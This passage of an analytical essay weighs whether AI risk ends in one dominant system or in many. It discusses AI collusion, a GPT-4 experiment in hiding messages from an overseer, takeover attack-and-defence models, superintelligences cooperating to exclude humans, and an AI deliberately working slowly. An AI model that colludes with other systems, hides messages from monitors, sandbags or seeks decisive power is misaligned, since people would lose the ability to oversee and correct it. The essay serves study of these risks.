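Their example of collusion comes from the German petrol market, where many stations began to adopt automatic pricing software in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations. The results strongly suggest that the programs had learnt to keep prices high without the station owners needing to agree on anything.

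Collusion also affects plans for controlling a single dangerous AI. Cotra suggested that people might use other models to help supervise Alex. Several safety methods similarly have one AI check or argue against another, and they fail if the two cooperate. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model, past an equally capable overseer, 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5.

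Small faults can also add up across a network. Suppose that a task passes through 50 AIs, each of which does its part correctly 99 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that the whole task goes right is

*0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61*

A developer who tested any one of the 50 would find it very reliable.

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI, including the basic problem of alignment, "while not diminishing its importance". They therefore don't cover a misaligned superintelligence that overpowers everyone. They also chose examples less severe than extinction, such as overpriced petrol. Their report is good evidence that tests of single systems miss real failures, but it doesn't tell us much about whether such failures could end civilisation.

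### General intelligence as a network

Both sides of the dispute usually picture AGI as a particular model that somebody trains. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind question this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of AIs that can together do whatever people can, though none is general on its own. They acknowledge Drexler's AI services as a forerunner.

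They give the example of a financial report. One AI asks a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. With enough specialists, and a standard way for them to find and hire each other, such a network might handle almost any task.

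Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to push in this direction. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs. Say that it costs $1 per task and a specialist costs 5 cents, and that only 50 tasks in every 1,000 need the powerful model. Giving it everything costs $1,000, whereas sorting the tasks first costs

*50 × $1 + 950 × $0.05 = $97.50*

These prices are invented, but a gap like this gives businesses a reason to use many AIs. It is a weaker reason to think that general intelligence will come from many systems. In the example, one model still handles the 50 hardest tasks, and those may be the ones that matter for safety.

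The patchwork hypothesis also relies on individual models having large gaps in their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In May 2026, METR, which measures this, estimated the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Skill at long programming tasks isn't general intelligence, but a model with fewer gaps has less need of a network to fill them.

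If a patchwork did become generally intelligent, people might not notice, because there would be no new model to test. The change could come slowly, as skills accumulated, or suddenly, when somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of AIs that routinely solve problems none of their members can, and for "intelligence cores", clusters that stay together and exchange unusually large amounts of information. Nobody seems close to doing this in practice. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis and proposes institutions for an economy of AI agents, concedes that its own design can't detect such cores.

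To improve safety, Tomašev and colleagues propose supervised markets in which AIs trade with each other. Each AI would have a verified owner and a reputation to lose. Taxes would discourage it from burdening the others, and circuit breakers would halt trading if activity suddenly surged. They argue that such a market may be easier to govern than a single mind, because transactions are easier to see than thoughts. But a market completely cut off from the world is safe but nearly useless, and every connection that makes it useful gives a dangerous group of AIs a way out.

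They consider a patchwork AGI highly plausible but don't rule out a single AGI, and they think research on how AIs interact is important whichever comes first. They also take seriously the danger that one group of AIs might outcompete the rest and use its resources to resist correction, so they want to limit how much computing power any group can hold. They warn that a patchwork AGI could capture the institutions that supervise the market, which would make it hard to distinguish from a singleton even though it consisted of many programs.

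### The reply that one system would get there first

Someone who expects a singleton can accept nearly all of this and still think it is irrelevant. Economies take years to drift and networks take time to grow, so if one system gains decisive power first, it settles the future before either process finishes.

Soares gave a version of this reply in his 2022 answer to Drexler. He was discussing separate AI services, but the objection applies equally to the production web, whose companies need years to displace people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that the first powerful AI might cut the process short because, whatever its goals, it has a reason to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to interfere. They regard this as a natural first thought but too vague to settle the matter, so they built a model of attack and defence times.

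The reply is right that the order of events matters. If gradual disempowerment would take 20 years and an AI able to overpower everyone appears after five, the 20-year process never finishes. But the first five years could still be harmful. By the end of them, companies may have handed their decisions to AIs, and governments may have automated much of their police and armies. Sable needed a pandemic before people would stop resisting automation, and it would have had much less to do in a society that had already automated willingly. Gradual disempowerment can therefore make a takeover by one system easier, so someone who fears the takeover has reason to worry about both.

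A world of many systems also has to *stay* that way. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of decentralised AI, lists the continuing risk of takeover attempts among the dangers of such a world. If somebody had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one success in 50 years would be

*1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64*

The essay still suggests that concentrating power from the start might be worse, because one organisation could impose its values permanently and a single mistake would affect everyone.

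Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also lean towards many systems as the safer outcome. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good result. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, and humanity might keep some influence as a junior member of a coalition, as small countries do. They see the main danger as a long war between AIs, with people as civilian casualties.

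That comparison assumes AIs that seek power for themselves, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if all the AIs were loyal to their owners, because each owner would still be under pressure to replace people with machines. The aligned tenth in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example would be under the same pressure as the rest.

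## Does a short lead become a decisive one?

Whether a single system could win before such slow processes finish depends partly on how much a short lead matters. In most industries, a three-month lead decides very little. *AI 2027* claims that AI will be different, because a company whose AIs do its research can fit years of progress into those three months. The arithmetic is simple but relies on assumptions that may not hold.

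### How three months become twelve years

Imagine two companies that improve their algorithms at the same speed, with one of them three months ahead. The leader builds an AI that lets it make four months of ordinary progress every month. The follower continues at normal speed and builds the same AI three months later, by which time the leader has made another twelve months of progress. Both companies then run at four times normal speed, so the gap stays at twelve months of ordinary progress, although the follower is still only three months behind on the calendar.

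In general,

*gap = lag × multiplier*

OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 50 with Agent-4. At that rate, a three-month lag equals 150 months, or twelve and a half years, of algorithmic progress without the multiplier. The multiplier covers only algorithms, so the gap between the two companies' models is smaller than that.

The calculation also assumes the lag stays the same. It could grow if the leader used its AI to buy up chips or hire the follower's researchers. It could shrink because copying becomes far more valuable when the leader is moving fast. At a multiplier of 50, a follower that steals everything the leader knew one month ago cuts the gap from 150 months to 50.

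### When progress runs out

A high multiplier also brings the leader sooner to the point where further progress gets hard. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field that ordinary researchers would exhaust in five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days.

The follower catches up once the leader slows down. The table shows an example in which the multiplier is 50 and progress stops completely after another 150 months' worth. Progress is measured in months of ordinary research, counted from when the leader speeds up.

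| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 4 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 6 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The leader has an enormous advantage in month 3 and none in month 6. Real limits would be less abrupt, and the follower would probably close the last part of the gap slowly. But if there are limits, a lead gives its holder a few months to act, and whether the lead becomes permanent depends on what the leader does in that time.

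Progress could also stall long before any final limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think AI will very likely help with some parts of AI development more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting that step to 5 units lowers the total from 100 to 55. Even if the step needed no computing power, the total would still be 50, so efficiency can never more than double until somebody improves the first step. A leader would get such a spurt a few months before its rivals got the same one.

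### Using the lead in time

Whether a few months are enough depends partly on how quickly the leading AI can improve itself. If its capability doubles at regular intervals and the follower stays on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

*2^(lead ÷ doubling time)*

If capability doubles every two weeks, a leader with a twelve-week lead is 64 times as capable as its rival. If doubling takes twelve weeks, it is twice as capable, and if doubling takes a year, it is only about 17 per cent ahead. So a self-improvement loop can be real and still leave the leader with a modest advantage. If each round of improvement requires training a new model for three months, a company with a three-month lead will be just one round ahead. The company could improve faster if its AI also learned on the job, or if most of its gains came from better software around the model.

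The leader also has to turn capability into power before the follower catches up. An AI that broke into a rival's computers might ruin a training run within days, but winning elections or earning enough money to outbid everyone else for chips takes years. A three-month lead is therefore much more dangerous if cyberattacks can disable a competitor than if the leader has to rely on politics or trade.

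Being good at AI research may not help an AI much with military planning or persuasion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow kind to keep going. An AI might become superb at making training cheaper, where a computer can check the result, while improving much more slowly at tasks with no quick test of success. Military planning and persuasion could well be such tasks, in which case the AI's developer would have a huge lead in AI research but few ways of using it against anyone.

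The other developers might also join forces. If the leader is twice as strong as each of four rivals, it can beat any one of them, but the four together are twice as strong as it is. A coalition helps only while the lead is moderate, since four allies make little difference against an opponent 64 times as strong as each of them. The developers also have to recognise the threat in time and trust each other enough to act on it.

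### When attack is faster than defence

In the model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the outcome depends on the lag and on how long attack and defence take. A big gap in capability doesn't appear in the model directly, but it can shorten the attack or lengthen the defence.

The leader is certain to win if it can attack before the second AI has finished its takeoff. If attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, even a one-day lead guarantees a win. People who argue about whether leads last for weeks or months are assuming that defence is reasonably quick.

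Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that a short lead does not become decisive, based on research into computer security. If a program has 100 security holes and attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker's hole is still open. If the defender can find and fix 90 of them, an attacker who finds one has only a 10 per cent chance of getting in. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, and defenders may have it when both invest a lot. An AI company that fixes its weaknesses before a rival's AI arrives could considerably shorten the time it needs to defend itself.

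They also calculate the chance of a single winner when the three times are uncertain. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 and a defence 3, each uncertain by a few days at most, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes 30, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, and no one has measured any of the three times for an AI powerful enough to matter.

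In the simplest version of the model the leader always attacks, but a real AI might not want to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore let it compare its options. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, the leader attacks when

*p × V + (1 − p) × F > N*

where *V* is the value of victory, *F* the value of a failed attack and *N* the value of leaving its rival alone. Take a leader that values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If a failed attack is worth 40, it attacks when its chance of success is above one in three. If failure brings retaliation and is worth −100, it needs a chance above 80 per cent. They expect an attack in nearly every case unless failure carries a substantial penalty, because the leader also has to worry that the other AI will overtake it later.

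Their results become less favourable to a single winner when they add more AIs. The leader has to disable every rival and divide its resources among the attacks. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating them all is

*0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33*

An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has another reason not to attack. If it prepares an attack instead of a defence, a rival that is ahead of it might strike first.

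This leads Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein to suggest giving each AI less information about its opponents' abilities. But secrecy could have the opposite effect on people, because a government or rival company that can't see a dangerous lead can't respond to it, and one that wrongly imagines a lead may take more risks to catch up. Their other suggestions seem safer. Limiting the resources available to powerful AIs would slow attack and defence without changing the lag. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51, so the attack succeeds with a day to spare. If scarce resources make attack and defence take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 days but the defender is ready after 126 (the 51-day lag plus 75 days), so the attack fails.

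### How long leads last now

Measurements of current AI give some evidence about lags, but none about attack times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

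A developer's lead can last longer than any one model's time at the top, because the next leader may come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for another 98, which gave OpenAI more than six months in first place. In 2025, four successive OpenAI models led from April to November.

How long rivals take to match a score is a better guide. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it 103 days later, or about three and a half months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and scored 149.6. The 0.4-point difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in GPT-5's score, which could be anywhere from about 147 to 156, so it is fairer to say that Anthropic also took about three and a half months. By a strict count, it took six months, catching up with its next big release in February 2026.

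The gap was sometimes much smaller. Only 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, OpenAI released a model that scored slightly higher. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been out for 47 days. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and it occasionally revises old scores. If it counted only differences too large to be noise, some of the 17 leads would last longer.

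Models that anyone can download aren't far behind either. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these "open-weight" models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, with an average gap of 8 points. That is wide for four months, since Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, or less than 5 points every four months. The frontier had probably sped up recently. This is a small example of the lead arithmetic, in which the same lag in time means a larger gap in capability when the leader speeds up. But a few strong releases close together could produce such a speedup without any help from AIs doing research.

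For now, the leads are worth little. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AIs can complete had been doubling every four months since 2024. At that rate, a developer seven weeks ahead can handle tasks about a third longer than its rival's. That advantage may win customers, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it to take over the world.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

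The main argument for a decisive lead depends on AI doing much more of the research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Progress sped up at roughly the same time as reasoning models appeared and developers used more reinforcement learning, which could explain the change without AI doing more of the research. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a roughly straight line, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it curve upwards.

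Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers stopped adding people and computing power. In their model, that happens when the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. The return on research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They estimate this at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have been roughly tripling each year.
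2. The increase in research productivity from one more point on the capabilities index.
3. The effect of better algorithms on capability. They use 6.5, which means that the index rises by 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that it has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is

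*1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59*

For example, an improvement of 100 units would lead, through better AI, to a further 59 units, then 35, and so on, with the total levelling off at about 240. The ratio between rounds here is 0.59. If it were above 1, each round would be bigger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its simplest model, making researchers more productive can speed up progress without changing whether that progress feeds on itself, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that a loop has started.

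Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration is rough. They cite estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold for training the largest models to tenfold for the whole process of building one. If nothing else changes, 2.5-fold progress raises the threshold from 15 to about 18 per cent, while tenfold progress lowers it to about 7 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would already be enough. The 9 per cent is also uncertain, because it comes from people's own reports. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview.

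It is clearer that the feedback is growing than how strong it is now. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the Cunningham group wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that data, computing power or experiments might become bottlenecks, but they didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

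The gap between companies can grow even if the loop is not self-sustaining, because this requires only that AI speed up research by a large multiple. AI could make research four times as fast even while each further gain gets harder to find. Conversely, a self-sustaining loop need not give one company a decisive lead. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the way economic growth funds more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in theory becomes infinite. A six-year process gives several competitors time to take part, at least until the last few months.

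### Leads that rankings miss

Epoch AI's index mostly compares models that people outside the company that made them can test. A model needs results on at least four tests to get a score. Epoch AI's data for the comparison of leads includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician, but neither has a score.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners had already been using it to fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other causes may have contributed to the increase. But if Mythos was responsible for much of it, a model that most people couldn't use had a large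 effect on computer security, and the public ranking didn't reflect it. In this case the lead also helped defenders fix some of the vulnerabilities first.

A company that keeps its best model to itself can look much closer to its rivals than it is. If it is six months ahead but waits four months before each release, while its competitor releases everything immediately, its lead looks like two months. If the competitor is the one holding back, the lead can look larger than it is. In *AI 2027*, several competing models, including one that anybody can download, match or beat OpenBrain's best public model in early 2026, while OpenBrain is already using a better one for its own research.

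### Why a close race can still produce a winner

Today's close race isn't good evidence against a singleton, because the theory mostly doesn't predict a wide gap yet. It predicts that small leads will grow when AI takes over the research, and until then it is compatible with a new leader every seven weeks.

A short lead might not become large until late in the process. Suppose that capability follows the kind of accelerating curve Davidson used for national economies, and that the leading developer's capability would become infinite after 72 months. If its rival is three months behind, the leader is only 8 per cent more capable in month 36, but twice as capable in month 69 and four times as capable in month 71. Anyone who measured the gap halfway through would conclude that the lead hardly mattered. No real system can follow this curve to the end, but a feedback loop that gets stronger could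 behave like it for a while.

A close race still makes it harder for the leader to win decisively. If the nearest rival is three weeks behind instead of nine months, the leader has much less time to act and probably more rivals to defeat. With a multiplier of 50, a three-week lead is worth about three years of ordinary progress, compared with almost 38 years for a nine-month lead. The shorter lead might still be decisive, but the leader would need a faster attack. Someone who expects a singleton can accept a close race at every stage until the last, so the closeness of the present race neither refutes nor supports that view.

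### What would settle the question

Developers could provide some of the most useful evidence now, because they know when each of their models first worked internally, and those dates would show the real lags between companies. An independent body could compare the dates without publishing the models' abilities. If the leading companies' internal models stay within weeks of each other while AI does more of the research, then ideas and methods are spreading quickly, and a lone leader becomes less likely. If the time between them stays the same but the gap in ability keeps widening, then the lead is growing as *AI 2027* predicts.

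It would also help to know how much of the research AI is doing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AIs, and what share of technical advances come from AI. A simple first step would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff makes little difference, experiments are limiting progress, and a company can't pull far ahead just by running more AI researchers. A randomised trial that gave some teams a more capable model than others would provide stronger evidence. If the estimate of 9 per cent rises well past 15 and stays there, the loop is probably sustaining itself. The time each round of the loop takes would then matter as much as the strength of the feedback.

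None of this would show whether a lead is enough to defeat anybody. To find out, somebody would have to test models from different generations against each other, for example by having the newest one attack a copy of a real company's network while one from three months earlier defends it. If the older model usually keeps the attacker out, even a large gap on the index may not be decisive. If it loses every time, and adding several more defenders doesn't help, a lead of a few months could be decisive.

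## Would several superintelligences act as one?

AIs can check each other, or join forces against a leader, only if they are on different sides. Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligences would stay on different sides. In item 34 of *AGI Ruin*, he imagines twenty of them with different goals, sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". People can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't tell which of its promises it would keep.

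In item 35 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky expects plans to play AIs off against each other to fail once the AIs can reason about each other's code, or even about what that code probably contains. In his example, people ask one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines. The checker's secret goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, and the designer's is to fill it with staples. Even without knowing the checker's goal, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve them. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably "behave as a single agent".

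Item 35 is a stronger claim than item 34. The twenty AIs only have to agree about people to push them aside, and could keep competing with each other afterwards. They would behave as a single agent only if they had a lasting arrangement that covered everything they might fight over. A group with that arrangement would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A race that ended in a twenty-way tie would then leave people no better off than a race with one winner.

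### Two programs that read each other

The theory behind this starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These payoffs come from Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, with the first player's payoff first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
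|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two selfish players therefore get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changed the game by letting each player submit a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. Neither player can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. The players meet only once, so neither is cooperating to protect a reputation or avoid revenge.

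Cooperation that depends on two programs being identical breaks easily. Critch points out that if one player adds a comment that doesn't change how its program runs, the programs are no longer identical and both defect. AIs from different companies would never match exactly.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's system of logic proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same assumption when it goes through the argument.

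Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate.

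1. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Then each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates.
2. A FairBot that can prove this cooperates, so both do.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the two programs' code, so the system can prove that "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof, cooperates and gets 2.

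This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. Critch proved a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot was too generous, because it cooperates even with a program that would cooperate with anybody. Their improved version, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but exploits the unconditional cooperator, scoring 3 to its 0. They defend this with the example of a cold virus, which has "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, though nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Item 34 suggests that superintelligences might see people in much the same way, which would put people who simply trusted them in the position of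 the unconditional cooperator.

### What the proofs leave open

Programs that can read each other may still not cooperate. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player would gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to hurt it. In the game above, that minimum is 1. In one such equilibrium, the second player always cooperates and the first cooperates 60 per cent of the time. The first then gets an average of 2.4 and the second gets 1.2, which is less than the second would get from an equal split but more than it would get from mutual defection.

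The AIs would still have to bargain over which deal to make. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems. They find it easier to imagine two agents cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma than three agents agreeing on how to divide a prize, which they lose unless a majority accepts a split. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would face a similar problem in dividing the universe.

Small differences in design can also reverse the result. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect. It sounds friendlier than FairBot, but if two copies play each other and can search long enough, they both defect, by Löb's theorem. The length of the search matters too. If the program can search only for proofs of up to ten characters, it can't prove that even an always-defecting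 opponent will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

A superintelligence that understood all this could choose its rule carefully. But the mathematics shows only that agents *can* cooperate after reading each other's code, not that they will. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial and warn that the necessary computations might take impossibly long.

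### Can one neural network verify another?

Rival companies keep their models' weights secret. Even if one AI gave its weights to another, the second would have to verify that the first was actually running on them. Yudkowsky tries to get around this by letting AIs rely on probable knowledge of each other's code. An AI that knows how its rivals' developers work might guess well enough what sort of AI they have built.

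It would then have to predict what that AI will do. FairBot is a few lines long, whereas a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can read a rule for keeping promises off them. A superintelligence might manage it, and its predictions wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose that each AI cooperates if it judges the other to be honest, and that it judges correctly with probability *r*, whether the other is honest or only pretending. An honest AI that meets another honest AI gets on average

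*2r² + 3r(1 − r) + (1 − r)² = 1 + r*

A pretender that always defects gets 3 − 2*r* against an honest AI. Honesty therefore pays better if *r* is above two-thirds.

That isn't a very high standard, but it depends on the stakes. If the AI that cooperates with a cheat gets −100 instead of 0, *r* has to be above 99 per cent. A bargain in which one side could destroy the other is closer to this case. An AI that expected to face such tests would also have a reason to make itself hard to judge.

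The AIs wouldn't need to understand each other if they could build something simpler that both can inspect. In a version of the paperclip story in *AGI Ruin*, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that the new AI would share the universe between the two of them. The two rivals in *AI 2027* do much the same when they design Consensus-1 together. They then need to understand only the new AI, but they still have to solve the alignment problem of making sure it will do what they intended.

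### The bargain in AI 2027

Gatlen Culp doubts that the AIs in *AI 2027* could solve that problem in time. He accepts that they might gain from a deal, but he has objections about carrying it out. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that DeepCent's AI is dangerous enough to make Agent-5 prefer a deal, if negotiating has no downside. He describes all his probabilities as intuitions.

Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent's AI, which can't easily tell whether Agent-5 is cheating in the design of their joint successor. Culp compares this to the market for used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a bad car offer less for every car. DeepCent's AI would want a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps larger than Agent-5 would accept. The two AIs would also have to combine their goals, which are spread through their networks and hard to extract. Culp thinks there is about a 90 per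 cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99 per cent accuracy. In the meantime, people might become suspicious or somebody might build a stronger AI.

He has a similar doubt about Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 in about a month. He gives Agent-4 about a 7 per cent chance of aligning its successor well enough in that time, and about a 21 per cent chance of believing that it has. An AI that isn't sure its successor is aligned might deliberately work slowly.

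Culp suggests a simpler contract, which he compares to Russian roulette. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40 per cent of the time and DeepCent's AI 10 per cent. They could instead hold a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of deleting DeepCent's AI and a 20 per cent chance of deleting Agent-5. Each would double its chance of survival, and they would not have to combine their goals.

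But the loser has a reason to back out after the draw. If DeepCent's AI accepts deletion, it has no chance, whereas if it breaks the contract and fights, it still has a 10 per cent chance. Agent-5 knows this in advance. Culp points out that no more powerful party exists to enforce the result.

In Tennenholtz's game, a player can't swap its program after the other has read it. Real AIs might be able to get around a promise by rewriting themselves or leaving copies elsewhere. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that cooperation often needs institutions because promises can be broken. Institutions can make a promise binding, change the payoffs, or link one decision to many later ones, as trade negotiations do. Two AIs could divide a deal worth 100 units into 100 steps, so that a cheat would gain one unit and lose the rest. That would work well for sharing computing power, but not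 for deletion, which can't be done in instalments.

Culp's objections are strongest for AIs of unequal ability that have only a few months and must hide from human overseers. They carry less weight against Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, which might have much longer and be far better at designing contracts. But Yudkowsky's argument works only if the AIs can solve these problems, and saying that they are very intelligent doesn't show that they can.

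### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler, who proposed AI services as an alternative to a single agent, thinks people can prevent collusion by design. He argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He has in mind several AIs that propose answers to questions, and others that act as critics and auditors, looking for mistakes and lies.

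In Drexler's view, collusion is easy among a few similar AIs that talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that their partners are in the same position. It becomes hard when there are many AIs with different training, opposing tasks and few ways to communicate, especially if each makes a single decision without remembering earlier ones. It also helps if one honest critic is enough to expose a plot. Suppose that each of ten critics would report a dangerous design with a probability of 30 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is

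*1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97*

Drexler insists on diversity because ten copies of one model that reason identically will either all report it or all stay silent, so the chance of a report is still only 30 per cent.

Drexler claims only that *some* arrangements of superintelligent systems would resist collusion. This is enough to refute the claim that all of them would collude, and one arrangement that fails to resist collusion isn't a counterexample. Yudkowsky's paperclip and staples example has one designer and one checker, which is close to the conditions under which Drexler himself says collusion is easy.

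Yudkowsky has replied to Drexler that he doesn't expect a formal proof, and that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would fail to cooperate. He doubts that developers could produce such a set with present training methods. He accepts that they might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asks, as in his argument about pivotal acts, how weak AIs would stop somebody else's stronger one six months later. Drexler answers that people could use weak AIs to plan and build defences in advance, while the defenders still have far more resources than any attacker.

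Drexler seems right that collusion isn't inevitable in a system designed to prevent it. But the twenty superintelligences in item 34 are rivals with no common designer, and nobody would limit their messages or wipe their memories. Developers also have a commercial reason not to use his design, because agents are more useful when they remember their work and can consult other agents. His argument supports a safety method that careful developers could adopt, but it's much less reassuring if developers don't adopt it.

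### Could people hold the balance?

Even if people can't read a superintelligence's code, they might have something to offer it. One argument for having several AIs is that people too weak to defeat any of them could still decide which one wins. Suppose two hostile AIs have strengths of 50 and 45, and people have a strength of 10. On their own, people would lose to either AI, but if they join the weaker one, their side has 55 against 50.

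This works for a limited time. When people's strength falls to 4, the weaker AI and its human allies have a combined strength of only 49, and the stronger AI no longer has to care whom people support. People also have to choose before the AIs reach a deal, and both AIs would make attractive promises. If people can't tell which promise is sincere, they may help one AI win and then no longer be useful to it.

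People's prospects are better if one of the twenty superintelligences is aligned. It could read the others' code, bargain on people's behalf and refuse any deal that left humans out. People wouldn't need to understand the other nineteen, though they would need good reason to trust the one that represented them.

Including people might also take little from each AI. If twenty AIs share the universe equally, each gets 5 per cent. Adding humanity as an equal party reduces that to about 4.8 per cent. A few AIs with even a mild concern for people might accept that loss. Besides people's inability to verify code, Yudkowsky's argument for exclusion therefore requires that none of the AIs cares enough about people to give up a little, and that people no longer have anything worth trading.

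### Experiments with language models

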